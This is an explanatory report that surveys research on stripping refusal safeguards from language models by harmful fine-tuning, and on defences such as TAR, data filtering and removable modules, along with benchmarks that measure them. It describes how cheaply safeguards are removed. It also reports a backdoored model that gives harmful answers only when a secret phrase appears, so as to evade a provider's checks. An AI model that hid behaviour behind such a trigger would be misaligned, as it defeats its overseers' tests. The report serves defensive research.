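Ten examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo must already have been able to answer most of those requests, and the retraining only stopped it from refusing them.

Refusal training comes after pre-training and is much smaller in scale. It makes refusal the most likely response when a request looks harmful, but training on a few examples that reward answering can make the model likely to answer again. Qi and colleagues describe the changes made by safety training as "relatively surface-level".

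Later work supports this. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused, which helps explain how a slight change can affect refusals on every subject at once. Dombrowski and colleagues tested models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking before and after removing their safeguards, and the Llama models' scores barely changed. The largest scored 85% on biology both times.

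Shallow refusals can still work well against someone who can only type requests. Before retraining, Llama 2's answers received the worst grade on almost none of the 330 test requests. But refusals offer little protection once a person can change the model's weights.

An obvious remedy is to remove the knowledge as well. *Selective Capability Removal* tested methods that a developer could apply to a finished model after finding a dangerous ability. The method had to work on a finished model, withstand attempts to restore the ability, and leave related useful skills intact. None of the methods met all three requirements. The experiments used harmless stand-ins (recalling facts and running code), so the result is only indirect evidence about weapons knowledge. Other researchers have tried to keep the knowledge out of models from the start, or to train safeguards that resist retraining.

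### The safety gap

If refusals hide an ability without removing it, a test of the model as released will understate what the model can do for someone who strips them. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the non-profit FAR.AI, proposed a way to measure the difference. They multiply two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge × compliance.

Knowledge is the share of multiple-choice questions the model gets right in a subject such as biology. The questions are harmless but cover topics related to weapons. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests, such as how to spread a disease, that the model answers instead of refusing. The safety gap is how much knowledge multiplied by compliance increases when someone removes the safeguards.

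For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, the biology figures before removal were 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.03. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples they were 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The gap is therefore about 0.65. For the smallest model, the product went from 0.57 × 0.02, or 0.01, to 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33, a gap of 0.32. The same sum for the five sizes looks like this:

| Weights (billions) | Knowledge | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Safety gap |
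|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. It mostly does, but the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it already complied with 18% of the requests before retraining. Part of the trend also comes from how well the retraining worked on each model. If the smallest model had ended up complying 80% of the time, like the largest, its product would have been 0.46 instead of 0.33. So around a third of the difference between those two products comes from the retraining rather than from knowledge.

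A model can have a small gap and still be unsafe. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models complied with 74% of the biology requests as released, so there was hardly any safeguard to remove. Retraining made it slightly less knowledgeable and less compliant, so its gap was negative. For someone deciding whether to publish a model, the product after removal is more useful than the gap.

Even that number is a rough guide. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, and answering such questions is very different from helping someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that their measure will overstate the danger if models are worse at harmful tasks than at the harmless questions. They also studied only two families of models. The fine-tuning also degraded the models somewhat, though it affected big ones less. On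 a trivia test, the quality score of the smallest Llama fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while that of the largest fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

The measure gives developers a strong reason to test a model with its safeguards off before publishing it. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done this.

### Thousands of modified models

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported in November that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

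*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a more systematic count by the security firm 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164 held compressed copies, made by other people so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The total differs from Stokel-Walker's partly because Stokel-Walker counted labels, while 10a Labs searched for keywords and had a language model sort the results.

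The compressed copies stay online when Hugging Face deletes an original, but three accounts produced 52% of them. One of those accounts, which had 936 compressed copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A host could probably make these models much harder to find by acting against a few prolific accounts.

Neither count measures how many people use the models or what they use them for. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 published applications built on them and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or something similar. It called the rest ambiguous. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots. Many of the underlying models are small (41% of the listed pages involve models with 3 to 8 billion weights), so a raw count probably exaggerates the danger.

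Before November 2025, people published about 89 original modified models a month. Then somebody released software that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338. But the growth in applications had begun months earlier, when the models became easier to install. 10a Labs concludes that use depends more on convenience than on the number of models available. That fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that takedowns hinder casual users.

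Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or produce malicious code, but are unclear about models that simply never refuse. In early October the company removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available a month later. The company did not answer his questions about the difference. Both Hugging Face and its new owner, the chip maker Nvidia, have a commercial interest in hosting open models.

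The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine", which fairly describes what the ambiguous applications seem to need. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone the finished product is different. Arditi, whose research helped make removal easier, said he felt "a bit torn".

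### Whether closed services are any better

These results can be read as showing that open release cannot preserve refusals. For ordinary refusals, the evidence for this is about as strong as any in the field. Developers have had three years to respond, and people still publish versions of new models with the refusals removed. A developer who releases weights should assume that anyone who wants the model without refusals will have it, and should judge the release on that basis.

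The results can also be read as a warning about closed models, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed and retraining on ten examples affected it more than it affected Llama 2. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the 2023 study's researchers wrote that closed models with a fine-tuning service are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile" than people assume. Gomes goes further and argues that restricting access to weights therefore addresses the wrong problem.

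The brief is right that a rule should not treat a model as safe merely because its weights are secret. But a provider that sells fine-tuning still controls the training, the fine-tuned model and the customer's account, and can intervene at each point.

A provider can start by screening the training data. Microsoft checks what customers upload to its Azure service and stops the job if it finds too much harmful material. The filters of 2023 were poor at this. OpenAI's public filter flagged only 17 of the 100 harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' largest training set. GPT-4, which they had used for grading, flagged all 100, so better screening was possible, but it missed the ten separate examples with no harmful content. A provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples, the rate of worst-grade answers fell from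 91.8% to 23%, still far worse than the original model.

The provider can then test the result. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company checks each finished model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if it fails too often in any category. One category covers instructions for illegal acts, but none is specific to hacking or biological weapons. A dishonest customer can also try to evade such tests by training a model to behave well unless a request contains a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues made one that gave worst-grade answers to 4.2% of requests without the phrase and 63.3% of requests with it. More thorough inspection helps somewhat. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI auditor that caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs designed to evade simpler checks, while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent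 ones.

If a harmful copy gets through, the provider still runs it and can filter its answers, withdraw it and close the customer's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* page warns that an entire organisation can lose its access after repeated violations. A banned customer may come back under another name, but has to start again and risk detection each time. Someone who has retrained a downloaded model faces none of these checks.

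Screening requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which some honest customers cannot allow. A provider can also stop selling fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027, though customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI has not cited safety as a reason. Tessl, a software vendor, noted that Google still sold fine-tuning of its models, as did Anthropic through Amazon.

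From January, people will no longer be able to repeat the 2023 experiment through OpenAI's self-serve platform, but anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still do so.

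## TAR: safeguards trained to survive modification

Since a little fine-tuning undoes ordinary refusals, some researchers have tried to train models to resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced one such method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They reported that a TAR-trained model kept its safeguard through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning meant to remove it. Independent tests have since found that this result depends heavily on how the model is fine-tuned, and that the model loses much of its ordinary ability.

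In each training step, the training program shows the model a batch of examples, 32 or 64 in many of these tests, and slightly adjusts the weights in response. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them for a limited number of steps, usually 500. They left out attackers who could spend a large fraction of what the original training cost, because those attackers could train their own model. They also left out jailbreaks.

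### Rehearsing the attack

TAR starts with a conventional safeguard. For weapons-related subjects, the team trained the model so that hazardous text sets off random signals inside it, while ordinary text still produces sensible predictions. This safeguard alone lowered the model's score on weapons-related biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But after retraining, the score rose back to 61.6% on average.

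The second stage uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, the program retrains the model on hazardous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and checks how well the retrained version handles such material. In the outer loop, the program restores the weights the model had before the simulated attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would work less well. The adjustment also repairs damage to the model's ordinary ability. The team ran the outer loop 750 times, for a total of about 48,000 steps of simulated hostile retraining.

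Mathematically, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[H(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × K(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights an attacker produces by retraining the model from θ, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. H is low when the retrained model is still useless on hazardous text. K is low when the model still works well on ordinary text before any attack. The developer uses λ₁ and λ₂ to set how much each aim counts.

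The choice of H mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues chose one that rewards uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and their H is lowest when the retrained model spreads those probabilities evenly. This held the attacker back throughout the simulated run. An obvious alternative is to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, but a model trained that way learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of retraining, and the attacker then recovered quickly.

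K has two parts. One is the usual measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. The other penalises the model if its internal signals on that text drift from their values before the second stage.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect 64 later steps takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. As an approximation, the program calculates how the retrained weights would have to change to make the attack fail, and applies that change to the original weights.

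### What the first tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, making separate versions for biology, chemistry and hacking. They tested these on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker or hacker would need, but the answers aren't dangerous. They attacked each version by retraining it in up to 26 ways, then averaged the scores. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the earlier method that held up best. The last two columns give pre-attack scores on a general-knowledge test, excluding the related subjects.

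| Subject | Hazard score, no safeguard | Hazard score after retraining, LLMU | Hazard score after retraining, TAR | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR did far better than earlier methods. It was trained against attacks of only 64 steps but withstood most attacks of 500 steps. It also lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer can reduce this loss by lowering λ₁. With λ₁ at 1 instead of 4, the biology version still scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but its hazard score after retraining rose to 39.9%.

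TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After attackers retrained the models, the TAR version gave harmful answers 63.9% of the time, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The team also checked that harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazard score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR blocks an attack, the retrained model also loses its general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as a problem for the attacker, but acknowledge that it could also affect honest users whose data includes some of the restricted material.

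### The retest

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, then tested TAR's published biology model with another team (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). They repeated three of the original attacks, using the original code and 1,000 training steps. Two of these attacks had originally recovered nothing, and the third had brought the hazard score to about 45%. They ran each attack five times with the training data in a different order. For all three attacks, the most successful run brought the score above 60%, close to that of a model with no safeguard.

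Other small changes also weakened TAR's protection. Attacks succeeded more reliably with a widely used training program than with the original team's own, and with a modest change to the settings, they consistently recovered the model's knowledge. Qi and colleagues even recovered some knowledge from an earlier version of the TAR model without retraining it. The model scored 25% when they asked the questions in the standard test format, and over 45% when they used its normal chat format and read its full answers.

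Tamirisa and colleagues investigated these results and found faults in their own work. Some of the ordinary text they had used to preserve the model's abilities contained biology that the model was supposed to lose. Cleaning the data fixed the problem with the chat format. They also found that a software fault had overridden their random shuffling, so their tests had presented data in orders already used in TAR training. After correcting this, they agree that the results at 1,000 steps vary from run to run, but maintain that nearly all the attacks they tried still fail consistently at 500 steps. Qi and colleagues describe the earlier claim as resistance for up to 5,000 steps, whereas the figure in the published abstract is "hundreds".

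The two teams now agree on most of the facts but disagree about how to summarise them. The main TAR results are averages over many attacks, most of which are variations on a single method. An attacker, however, will use whichever attack works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 attacks leave a model scoring 25% and two bring it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like a success, but anyone who tries one of those two attacks recovers the knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that a security claim should report the worst case, and I think that is hard to dispute when the potential harm is a biological weapon.

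Like several other defences that Casper and colleagues reviewed, TAR can fail against kinds of tampering that its training did not include. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that a developer can add such an attack to the training. In one case, this cut the hazard score after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. But a developer can do this only for attacks discovered before release.

Qi and colleagues suggest rating safeguards the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. TAR's developers could similarly claim that it resists certain kinds of fine-tuning for 500 steps, and outsiders could test that claim.

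### Hidden knowledge and lost ability

The retest also cast doubt on whether TAR removes knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on the text that TAR was meant to leave alone, which should have taught it nothing about weapons, but the hazard score largely recovered. The knowledge must have remained in the weights, with something blocking the model from using it. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mostly by making the first few steps of retraining unstable, so that the attacker damages the model.

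They also found that the general-knowledge test had missed most of the damage to the model. On a set of school-level maths problems, its score fell from 74.4% without TAR to 4.8% with it. On a programming test, it fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model often produced nonsense, even when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It also became more likely to answer harmful requests outside biology. The share it answered in one set of these requests rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, probably because the new training had overwritten some of its original refusal training.

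These losses would make the biology version of TAR unusable for most purposes. The model can no longer do arithmetic, and its safeguard still fails if an attacker tries a few times.

### TamperBench

Until recently, each team that proposed a defence chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published a common test, *TAMPERBENCH*, in February 2026. They tampered with 21 open models in nine ways, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and direct interference with a model's internal signals. For each combination of model and method, they ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result.

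They score harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. They count a result only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on a test of general ability, because a broken model can otherwise look dangerous. One Qwen model seemed very compliant after heavy retraining, but its general score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little help to a criminal.

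All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most had at most 8 billion weights, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights produced scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so size didn't seem to help.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 with special defences. The published TAR model had the lowest worst-case harmfulness, about 0.76 compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. However, its general capability score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without TAR. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues rebuilt TAR and applied it to three models, it lowered average harmfulness on one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

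TamperBench measures answers to harmful requests, the task on which TAR did worst in its developers' tests. The retest by Qi and colleagues is therefore better evidence than TamperBench of how well TAR hides biological knowledge.

### TamperTest and the tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object to testing a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then fails is harder to misuse than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results into a tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

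TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the total. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong. Capability is its average score on three general tests. The integral is the area under the curve of safety times capability. The published figures lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the run.

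Multiplying the two scores stops a model from doing well just by being useless. Multiplying them at each moment, rather than multiplying their averages, also matters. For example, a model might have a safety score of 0.9 and a capability score of 0.1 for the first half of the attack, and the reverse for the second half. Both scores average 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. But the product at every moment is only 0.09, which better reflects that the model was never both safe and useful.

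Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model came first with 0.358, though it had no special defence, and they suggest its carefully chosen training data may be why. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. TAR came last, with 0.145 in the published ranking and 0.161 in the discussion. Its capability score was 0.144 and its safety score was 0.917, which means it got about 92% of the biology questions wrong. Guessing would get about three-quarters wrong, so the TAR model was probably often failing to give a usable answer.

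The integral lowers a model's rating when hostile retraining ruins the model's general ability. This choice is debatable, since Tamirisa and colleagues count that outcome as a successful defence. Their view is reasonable if misuse is the only concern, because a ruined model is no use to an attacker. But TAR had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it, so this argument doesn't excuse its poor result. The integral also averages over time, whereas an attacker needs only one good version, which can be saved. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions from each test, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

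TamperBench is probably more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because it searches for the worst outcome. TamperTest is better for comparing defences during development, when it helps to know at what point each one fails.

### What the steps cost

Teams that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most, and even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

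That works out at very roughly a cent a step. The whole bill is

cost of removal = attempts × steps per attempt × price per step + data and labour.

At a cent a step, a 500-step attack costs about $5, and five attempts at 1,000 steps each, as in the retest of TAR, cost $50. A search through 40 settings at 500 steps each costs $200. Large models are more expensive to train, and if a step cost a hundred times as much, the same search would cost $20,000. A tenfold improvement in resistance would raise the cost of the search to $2,000 for a small model and $200,000 for a large one, and the higher figure would start to exclude many people.

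TAR also requires a lot of computation from defenders. Its training includes 48,000 simulated steps, almost a hundred times the 500 it is meant to resist, and Tamirisa and colleagues expect the method to be hard to scale to larger models.

Data and labour could be the larger obstacle for attackers. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether attackers would struggle to get suitable training data. They probably wouldn't struggle with TAR, because the knowledge is still in the model and training on harmless text can bring it back. In a July statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) still list reliably removing dangerous abilities from finished models as an unsolved problem. They call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out.

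### Who would be stopped

Modest resistance could help companies that would otherwise weaken a model's refusals by accident. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it did nothing against deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut the resulting harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another.

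A casual misuser who has never trained a model might also give up, but can usually download a copy that someone else has already modified. To stop casual misusers, a safeguard has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a modified copy.

A few hundred dollars is trivial for a criminal group with some technical skill. To deter the group, removing the safeguards would have to cost more than it expects to gain, or more than switching to another open model. Even $20,000 would probably not deter someone trying to make a biological weapon, given what a laboratory costs. Months of expert work might be a real obstacle and, unlike a few minutes of retraining, would give defenders more time to prepare.

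A safeguard could at most make its removal as expensive as training a comparable model from scratch, so no plausible level of resistance would stop a government that can train its own leading model. TAR adds a few dollars to the cost of each removal attempt.

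## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

TAR stopped a model from using what it knew about dangerous biology, but the knowledge stayed in the weights and a little retraining brought it back. A developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning it. A team from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit research group EleutherAI tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion weights in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They found that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, where earlier defences had failed within several hundred.

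*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* uses bomb-making as an example. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to build one, even if it never refuses a question about bombs.

### Filtering 400 million documents

According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the team had to search more than 400 million documents. Having a language model read them all would have cost too much, so the team first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 terms fairly specific to threat-related biology. An existing model, Llama 3.3, had picked out these terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. The team kept any document with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, without further review.

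The second filter was a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. It checked only the documents the term list had flagged, and let through those that used the terms harmlessly. This took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run lasted a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

The team then trained three main models from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. The first model got unfiltered data. For the second, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the term list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For the third, they filtered the first phase the same way but used the classifier in the second, which reduced removals in that phase to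 4.96%. Much of the general text removed for both filtered models was probably harmless, but the team preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers used the biology questions from WMDP, the test that Tamirisa and colleagues had used for TAR. They found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, well above chance. So they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

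On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. The team left TAR out because it was expensive and delicate to run. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension.

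Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering worked about as well as the best alternative. The researchers then retrained each model on the 24,453 threat-related documents, going through them twice for a total of 305 million tokens, and did this in four separate runs. But the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as the models with defences added after the original training.

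Retraining on harmless text gave clearer evidence that the dangerous knowledge was missing from the filtered models rather than hidden. When the team fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, much as TAR had when Qi and colleagues retrained it on harmless text.

However, the models would have had little dangerous knowledge even without filtering. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology questions, whereas the version of Llama 3 in the TAR experiments scored 70.5%. It may be harder to keep a stronger model ignorant.

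### The price of putting it back

The 10,000 steps of retraining used 305 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of the original training. The four retraining runs together took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one run would cost about $50, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for anyone who already had suitable text.

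O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap, and point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. They think a comparable collection for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, and that a dangerous one could be even harder to assemble.

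This would probably stop an amateur, but a determined group has an advantage that the WMDP results don't reflect. The filter removed documents from a collection of web text, so most of what the model missed was already public. A group that knew roughly what it wanted could collect similar material and have another language model sort it. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents, which would have saved an attacker much of this work.

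Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work for AISI, studied a case in which the missing data is easy to get. They trained models that predict the properties of proteins and left out viral proteins, whose sequences anyone can look up in public databases. Such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and developers of biological models already use this kind of filtering. The filtering worked as intended at first. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, the computing cost between $47 and $79.

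### Information in the prompt

Users can also supply missing knowledge without any training. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

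*Deep Ignorance* answers that someone who can find the abstract with a search tool can read it without the model's help. This is fair for the paper's own test, because its questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less reassuring for a large model, which could explain a difficult paper to a novice, compare it with ten others and help to plan the next experiment. Partly for this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to rely on filtering alone, though it ranks filtering among the most durable defences available. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, produced the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open models and would benefit from a safeguard that makes release acceptable.

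The same weakness could be useful in a closed model, because a provider could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for vetted researchers.

### Finer filters and larger models

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted words and phrases. Models can learn from such short pieces of text. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

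Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of only about 30. The model trained without medical words scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and in one answer it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It did slightly worse in biology but not in other subjects.

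Rathi and Radford's retraining results are weaker for document filtering, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*. Their word-level filter took 13 times as much retraining to undo as a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Their document filter took only 1.5 times as much, far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found. One possible reason is that O'Brien's team discarded anything that contained two suspicious terms, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against false alarms. Medicine is also a much broader subject and appears in all kinds of ordinary writing.

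A cautious filter may remove less dangerous knowledge. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model kept its useful abilities, but its score on a test of harmful ones fell by only 33% relative to guessing.

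Another approach is to make the missing subject harder to learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried training a model on false biology, but this failed and often left the model slightly better at the test. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by mixing ordinary training on filtered data with steps that adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $100 job, it would cost $2,000. A criminal group could afford that, though finding or repeating enough good text might be harder.

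Nobody knows how these results carry over to leading open models, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. All the 2026 experiments used models smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*. In these experiments, filtering left a larger gap in the knowledge of larger models, but the results conflict on how hard that gap is to close. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for proteins. If the share stayed at the one part in 1,800 found in *Deep Ignorance*, restoring the knowledge of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 billion tokens, and possibly far fewer if the share falls as models grow.

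### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering keeps the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer who wants to give them a model with that knowledge has to train a second one, which is very expensive. In July 2026, researchers from the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic proposed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a way to produce both versions in one training run (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

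Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights that does much of the processing. Roland and colleagues keep this core block and add a small block, or module, for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the layer is

core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x).

Here x is the signal entering the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

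During training, each batch of text is labeled by subject. On a virology batch, the program switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the rest of the model, the core, only half the time. On ordinary text it updates the core, and one time in five it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. The virology knowledge ends up mostly in its own module, which the developer deletes to publish a version without it.

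The separation is a compromise between keeping the model capable and removing sensitive knowledge. In a trial on children's stories, letting sensitive text update the core more often made the model better at everything, including the subjects it was supposed to lose.

They measure success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. A good result is close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and much lower for those it removes. The table shows results for the children's stories, where the "sensitive" subjects were topics such as alien encounters. Unlearning here means trying to erase the subject from a finished model.

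| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Subjects removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did almost exactly as well as training a separate filtered model for each case. The ratios for removed subjects look high because predicting a story about aliens mostly involves predicting ordinary English. The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, with one training run instead of five. In further trials with models of up to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subjects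 fell further behind as the models grew.

GRAM is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. With half the labels hidden, filtering left the removed subjects at 0.85, because the unlabelled virology went into general training. GRAM kept them at 0.60. A module that has begun to specialise seems to absorb similar unlabelled text. Real filters also miss documents, so this tolerance of missing labels could be GRAM's most useful property.

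The retraining test was mild, though. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the ability. They measured only how well the models predict text, so the results don't show whether a model without its virology module could help someone make a weapon. They also don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

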